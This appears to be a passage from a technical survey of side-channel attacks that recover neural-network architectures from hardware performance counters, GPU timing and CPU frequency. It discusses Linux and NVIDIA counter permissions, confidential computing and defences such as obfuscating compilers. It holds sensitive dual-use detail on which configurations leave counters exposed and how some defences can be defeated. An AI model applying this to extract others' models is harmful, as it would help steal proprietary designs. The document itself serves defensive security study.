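Repeating an inference and averaging the results reduces random error, but not bias, which shifts every result in the same direction. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the random error, $b$ is the bias and $n$ is the number of independent runs, the typical error of the average is

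$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With a random error of 5% and a bias of 3%, one run has a typical error of 5.8%. Averaging 100 runs reduces this to 3.04%, but more runs cannot bring it below 3%.

Multiplexing can cause either kind of error. In the example with a convolution and a pooling layer, suppose each run is equally likely to count misses in the first half or the second. Each estimate is then either 10,000 or 2,000, and the average over many runs approaches the true total of 6,000. It takes about 180 runs to reduce the typical error of the average to 300 misses, or 5%. But if the software always counts misses first when the network starts, every run gives 10,000, and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

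Devsot and colleagues encountered a bias like this in practice. After Huawei engineers replaced a short loop with a single, slower instruction, the sampling profiler consistently showed one library executing 6% more instructions, although a count for the whole process fell by 0.4%. The engineers spent weeks looking for a fault that didn't exist. The profiler records a position slightly after the instruction that triggered each sample, a delay known as skid. Skid alone mostly adds noise, but slow instructions hold up the ones behind them and so collect samples that belong to other instructions.

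Averaging can't separate layers that share every sample, either. In the earlier example, a thousand runs would give a precise average of 1,400 misses without showing that a 0.2 ms layer contributed 600 of them. More runs would help only if the sample boundaries fell at different points in the network each time and the observer knew where. Averaging can also mislead when a kernel has two typical durations, because the average may match neither.

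A classifier can tolerate a bias that is the same in its training data and in the attack, because it learns the biased values. The noise filtering that Kumar and colleagues describe wouldn't need to remove this kind of error. Bias matters if an attacker trains on profiles taken with a fixed clock and separate counts for each process, then observes a victim whose clock varies and whose counts include other programs.

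## Who can read the counters on deployed systems, and defences

On most current systems, ordinary users can count CPU events only for their own programs and can't read an NVIDIA GPU's counters at all. Administrators can widen this access, and whoever runs the host machine often has more access than its customers.

### CPU counters on Linux

Linux limits ordinary users with a setting called *perf_event_paranoid*. The table follows the Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security*.

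| Level | What an ordinary user can measure | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | One process or the whole machine, with no restrictions | Programs and operating system |
| 0 | One process or the whole machine, without some tracing features | Programs and operating system |
| 1 | One process | Programs and operating system |
| 2 (default) | One process | Programs only |

The default `perf_event_paranoid` level was 1 until Linux 4.6, released in 2016. Linux Audit notes that Debian-based systems may offer stricter levels, and Linaro's *Permissions* describes a level 3 that disables the measurements.

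Linux also checks the user's credentials, so "one process" normally means one of the user's own. To read counts for someone else's network, an observer therefore needs extra privileges, as in Alam and Mukhopadhyay's digit experiment, or an account shared with the victim. *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) lists an attack that recovers layer types from Intel counters among those that need no special privileges. This is very likely the attack by Kumar and colleagues. Under the default setting, it would work without special privileges only if the attacker's program ran under the victim's account.

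The default, level 2, does little to stop an observer who runs their own copy of the victim's program. It excludes operating system activity from the counts, which removes some noise, but nearly all of a layer's arithmetic happens in the program, so most of the signal remains.

The kernel documentation sorts monitoring data into four categories. It places event counts in the third and warns of sensitive process data only in the fourth, which includes memory contents and addresses. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that this understates the risk of event counts, since a series of them can reveal part of a network's design without any addresses.

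Linux also has a separate monitoring privilege, CAP_PERFMON, documented in an April 2020 change to the kernel's *doc/admin-guide*. An administrator can give it to a monitoring tool without giving the tool full control of the machine. But a program with this privilege bypasses the limits in the table, so an attacker who takes over the tool can count events for every process.

### NVIDIA's restriction

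NVIDIA restricted its GPU counters in response to the shared-GPU attacks in *Rendered Insecure*. Ober (2018) reported in *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* that the company planned to let administrators block ordinary programs from the counters. NVIDIA (2018) published a security notice on 9 November, and drivers with the new control followed in February 2019.

Naked Security, a security news site, rated the flaw's severity at 2.2 out of 10, while the vulnerability database Vulners lists NVIDIA's notice at 5.5, with a high impact on confidentiality. According to the official record, NVD's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, an attacker needs local access and can't exploit the flaw over a network. This requirement limits the risk on a desktop computer, but every customer on a shared server has local access of some kind.

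Naked Security also reported that users had to change settings by hand after installing the 2019 drivers. The restriction is now the default, according to Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a support page that the cloud provider Crusoe updated in March 2026. NVIDIA's help page for the resulting error message, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, dates the restriction to driver 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. On NVIDIA's embedded systems, users need administrator rights and must also enable profiling support in the device's configuration.

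NVIDIA has since made the permissions more flexible. Since the R565 drivers, the Linux monitoring privilege has also opened the GPU counters. The R610 drivers add three separate permissions, which an administrator can grant to individual users or groups:

- profiling within the user's own GPU context, which roughly means their own program;
- profiling the whole device;
- recording hardware traces of the whole device.

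The observer in *Rendered Insecure* needed only the counters for their own kernels, which even the narrowest permission provides. If the hardware still behaves the same way, granting only this permission on a shared GPU could allow the kind of attack that led to the restriction. The permissions also apply to every GPU the user can reach, so an administrator can't limit them to an unshared one. If the older setting still allows everyone to profile, the new permissions have no effect.

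The restriction matters most for experiments in which the observer shares the GPU. It would block the counter readings in *Rendered Insecure* and the link counters in *NVBleed*, but not the delays that *NVBleed* also measured. It would not stop the physical probes that *DeepSniffer* assumes. It also would not stop an attacker who owns the machine, such as the buyer of a product with a model inside, who is usually the administrator.

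The restriction could also stop InferNet's attacker, who has no administrator rights. Anwar and colleagues argue that not all cloud providers enforce it, that some deployments let ordinary users profile by default, and that older profiling software may still work in some containers. They give no figures for how common such deployments are. Their experiments ran on Google Colaboratory, a hosted programming service, and on their own server, so the results don't show how many commercial services are exposed.

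### Containers, virtual machines and partitions

A container packages a program with its libraries but shares the host's operating system and GPU driver. According to NVIDIA, profiling inside a container works only if an administrator has allowed access to the counters on the host or started the container with extra privileges. The host's access rules therefore also apply inside the container, at least when the provider keeps its software up to date.

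Virtual machines are different because the customer is often the administrator inside the machine. Kambli's page explains how to open the counters to other users by changing the driver's configuration. This is reasonable when one customer has the whole GPU, because the counters then cover only that customer's work. If several virtual machines share a GPU, the provider has to restrict counter access from outside them. Kim and colleagues report that Leaky DNN, the context-switch attack, still had counter access after NVIDIA's patch because the observer controlled the software in their own virtual machine. The attack inferred design details of three networks while they trained in another virtual machine on the same GPU.

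On NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, profiling is off by default, and the host's administrator enables it separately for each virtual machine. NVIDIA warns that a virtual machine with profiling enabled has access to counters for the whole GPU, which may include other customers' activity. On CPUs, the hypervisor controls whether a virtual machine gets any hardware counters.

Some server GPUs can also divide their hardware into partitions, a feature NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation and calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each partition has its own processing units and its own share of the cache and memory, so a tenant in one partition shouldn't affect another's cache misses, the main signal in *Rendered Insecure*. However, *Veiled Pathways* reports side channels that bypass MIG isolation without administrator rights, in a study that covers the GPU's video encoder and decoder and its connection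 to the CPU. It doesn't show that an observer in one partition can identify the layers of a neural network running in another.

### When the host reads the counters

In confidential computing, the customer doesn't trust the provider, so the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the host from reading or changing it. But the host still controls the physical processor, including many of its counters.

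Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *CounterSEVeillance*, tested what the host could learn from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The host could observe 228 counter events. By pausing the protected machine after each instruction, they obtained counts for single instructions rather than for milliseconds of work. They recovered a 4096-bit RSA encryption key from one signature in less than eight minutes, and reduced the search for a six-digit one-time password to about 31 guesses on average.

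They didn't attack a neural network, but the same access would remove several of the problems described in earlier sections. A host that can rerun the victim doesn't need to multiplex many events, and readings for single instructions never mix two layers. The host can also keep other tenants off the processor. An attacker would still have to work out which layer each stretch of instructions belonged to, and accuracy results from millisecond readings don't show how well that would work.

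AMD advised developers to follow existing good practice and avoid letting secrets determine which instructions a program executes or which addresses it reads. It also pointed to a feature, available from Zen 5 processors onwards, that virtualises the counters and is designed to prevent this kind of monitoring. Older processors lack this feature, so customers using them have only the programming advice.

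That advice is much easier to follow for a cryptographic key than for a network's architecture. A programmer can write an encryption routine that executes the same instructions whatever the key is. But a convolution and a pooling layer do different work, and to make them look identical, a program would have to give every pooling layer as much arithmetic as a convolution. In the earlier worked example, the pooling layer would need about 1,500 times as many operations.

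NVIDIA's H100 GPU disables its performance counters when confidential computing is fully enabled, to prevent side-channel attacks. Developers who need to profile can choose a separate mode that enables the counters but removes the security protections.

### What restricting access costs

Restricting access to the counters makes slow programs harder to fix, though it doesn't slow them down further. According to NVIDIA's Nsight Compute documentation, users without administrator rights can't profile at all when the restriction is on, and any attempt produces an error message. On a shared research server, these users must ask the administrator for access or work out why their code is slow without the profiler.

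Security tools can also lose access to the counters. Researchers have built detectors that look for side-channel attacks in hardware event counts on CPUs and GPUs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPU counters to check whether an attacker had altered a running program, by comparing its measurements with those from trusted runs. The tests, on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, covered four kinds of attack, including buffer overflows and Rowhammer, which corrupts data by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. Under controlled conditions, the best results were a 100% detection rate and no false alarms.

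*ShadowScope* also shows how monitoring can leak information. The software adds a small marker before and after each kernel to align a new run with its reference, and the markers show up in the counters. In a trace of the image network AlexNet, they separate the layers or kernels. Markers can also carry information about the input size. An unauthorised observer who could read these counters would get the layer boundaries that observers in other experiments had to infer.

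Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that administrators often disable the counters because of side channels. Their alternative, *ShadowScope+*, would do the checking in extra hardware on the GPU, so software would no longer need to collect the counts. They report an average slowdown of 4.6%, but chip makers would have to change their GPUs. Until then, an operator can give only one trusted monitoring program access to the counters, which preserves most of the benefit of the restriction as long as that program is secure.

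### Coarser readings, dummy work and random delays

Anwar and colleagues propose four countermeasures to InferNet: restricting the profiler, making its readings less precise, adding dummy work and randomising when kernels run. They didn't test any of them, and their own experimental results give some reasons to doubt the last three.

Making the readings less precise would protect a model only if they became very coarse. As described earlier, three kernel measurements were enough to identify nearly all of 60 architectures. If the profiler rounded each measurement to one of four values, there would still be 64 combinations, more than the number of architectures. Rounding to three values would leave only 27, but an attacker could also use the hundreds of other measurements in a full profile. The coarsest reading shows only whether a kernel ran, and the classifiers still identified about half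 the profiles from this kind of information. Readings this coarse would be of little use to a developer trying to find a slow kernel.

Limiting how often a user can read the counters should work better against an observer who needs a time series, because infrequent readings combine counts from neighbouring layers. InferNet is less affected because it uses totals for a whole run. Anwar and colleagues also suggest limiting repeated profiling, but their attack can identify a network from a single profile, so even a limit of one profile per user would not stop it.

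Adding dummy work changes the counter totals, and the amount needed depends on how similar the real network is to the one it imitates. For example, adding three dummy convolutions with the right shapes to a VGG-16 makes its arithmetic match that of a VGG-19. These layers add 4.2 billion multiply-adds to the original 15.5 billion, an increase of 27%, and the attacker would still know that the network was a VGG.

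Anwar and colleagues recommend varying the dummy work from run to run so that an attacker can't learn to subtract it. But random dummy work can only add to a total, so the lowest total over many runs approaches the true one. If the program adds zero, one, two or three dummy convolutions with equal probability, the chance that at least one of 20 runs contains none is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. A fixed disguise adds more overhead but doesn't have this weakness. In Hu and colleagues' noise test, 30% noise in the memory volumes only doubled the layer error rate, which is another reason not to rely on small random changes.

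Random delays between kernels add less overhead, but they don't change how many times each kernel runs or how long each run takes. They could disrupt an observer on a shared GPU, who sees only the combined timing. InferNet's aggregate profiles already smooth out irregular scheduling, so random delays seem poorly suited to stopping that attack.

### Changing how the network is compiled

A compiler can rearrange a network so that someone reading its counts would infer a different design, while its outputs stay the same. This is one of the few defences that can work against someone who owns the machine, because the rearrangement is part of the program. Li, He and colleagues built *NeurObfuscator* to do this and tested it against the version of *DeepSniffer* described earlier.

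The tool can split a layer into branches, widen it with extra channels, change which operations it fuses, and restrict the compiler's choice of code for a layer. Some of these changes add little running time. For instance, splitting the example convolution from 64 to 64 channels into two convolutions with 32 output channels each leaves the total arithmetic unchanged. The program has to read the input twice, which raises the minimum memory traffic from 1.75 MB to 2.56 MB and lowers the arithmetic intensity from 132 to about 90 operations per byte. Arithmetic still limits the layer's speed on the example processor, so it takes hardly any longer, but an observer sees two smaller layers. Adding 16 unused output channels to the original layer would add more running time, because it would increase the arithmetic by 25%.

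*NeurObfuscator* uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to find changes that mislead the attacker without exceeding a set slowdown. For a ResNet-18 that processes ImageNet photographs, the changes made the attacker's predicted layer sequence differ from the true one by 44 layers and slowed the network by 2%. In another test, also with a 2% slowdown, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 input and 93 output channels.

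These results were measured, so they are stronger evidence than the proposals above. But the search optimises the disguise against particular predictors, and a fair test would have to include an attacker who knows about the tool and trains on disguised networks. The results also cover only the layer sequence and layer sizes. An attacker who only wants to pick the network from a list might still recognise it, since a disguised ResNet-18 could have its own distinctive profile.

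*ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) addresses the problem that a disguised architecture may still be a good one. An attacker who copies it and trains it from scratch can get an accurate model without learning the original design. The method therefore searches for disguises that perform worse than the original when an attacker trains them. In tests on public collections of architectures, the copied design was up to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the disguise required 14% more arithmetic. This modest loss of accuracy suggests that hiding an architecture does more to protect the design itself than to prevent someone from building a competing model.

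### Separating tenants

Exclusive use of a GPU removes the third observer, because no other customer's program competes with the victim's layers for the hardware. It doesn't reduce accuracy or speed, but it wastes capacity. A service that keeps its GPU busy a quarter of the time would pay four times as much per request as it would if it paid only for the time it used. Exclusive use also doesn't protect against the host, and it gives an attacker who runs their own copy of the program a cleaner trace.

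Partitions are a compromise, as long as the provider never puts two customers in the same partition. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) as a defence against their time-slice attack, but they didn't test it.

Kim and colleagues also propose giving every program time slices of equal length, so that an observer learns nothing from how long it waits. Like exclusive use, this wastes GPU time. If two programs each get 2 ms and one needs only 0.5 ms, the GPU is idle for 1.5 ms of every 4 ms, or 37.5% of the time. Another proposal is to reduce the precision of the timing functions that ordinary programs can call, though Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other clocks. They also think existing detectors would miss their attack, because the detectors look for unusual hardware events and the attack causes very few.

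### Attacks that don't use counters

Blocking access to the counters removes one source of information about a network, but several others remain. In a test described earlier, which used virtual machines without counter access, Liu and colleagues identified five networks from the running time of the observer's own kernel. The three attacks in the table use other signals.

| Study | Signal | What the attack recovered | Accuracy | Access the attacker needs |
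|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Length of GPU time slices | Which of 20 networks was training | F1-score of 94.4% | An ordinary program on the same GPU |
| Park and colleagues | Time taken by interrupted instructions | Layers, their types and many of their settings | 93.6% to 97.3% | Control of the operating system |
| Malan and colleagues | CPU frequency | Which of 12 networks was running | 92.4% and 98.7% | An ordinary program on the device, and the ability to send requests |

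Kim and colleagues' attack needs the least access, and it worked on GPUs whose drivers had NVIDIA's security patches. When the victim trained on images that the attacker hadn't used, the average F1-score was 94.0%, compared with 94.8% for the same images, so the signal depends mostly on the network rather than the data. But a training run lets the attacker observe a whole pass through 4,000 images, while a single inference might fit into a few time slices.

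Malan and colleagues studied small Arm processors used in embedded devices. Linux adjusts the frequency of these processors according to how busy they are, and any user can read the current frequency. Different neural networks looked the same under continuous requests, because each one drove the processor to its highest frequency, but the researchers could distinguish them by varying the load. The attacker must also train a separate classifier for each frequency policy on an identical device.

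The frequency may reveal little more than how long each network takes. On one of the two processors, the 12 networks took between 4.7 and 119.6 ms per image, and any two times differed by at least about 5%. An attacker who can send requests can also time the answers, which might be enough to tell many of these networks apart if the connection is fast and steady. Comparing the frequency readings with response times alone would show how much the readings add.

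Park and colleagues recovered far more of the design. The program they attacked ran inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. For Darknet, one of three software libraries they tested, they recovered the number of layers, the layer types and several settings with 99.2% accuracy. With a more detailed analysis, they recovered further settings with an average accuracy of 90.9%. They tested the attack on randomly generated networks, and it didn't choose from a list of known architectures.

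The attacker must control the operating system, be able to run the network repeatedly, and have a copy of the program and the name and version of its library. A dishonest cloud provider could meet these conditions, but another customer normally couldn't. The attack works because each layer type calls different functions, so disabling the counters wouldn't prevent it.
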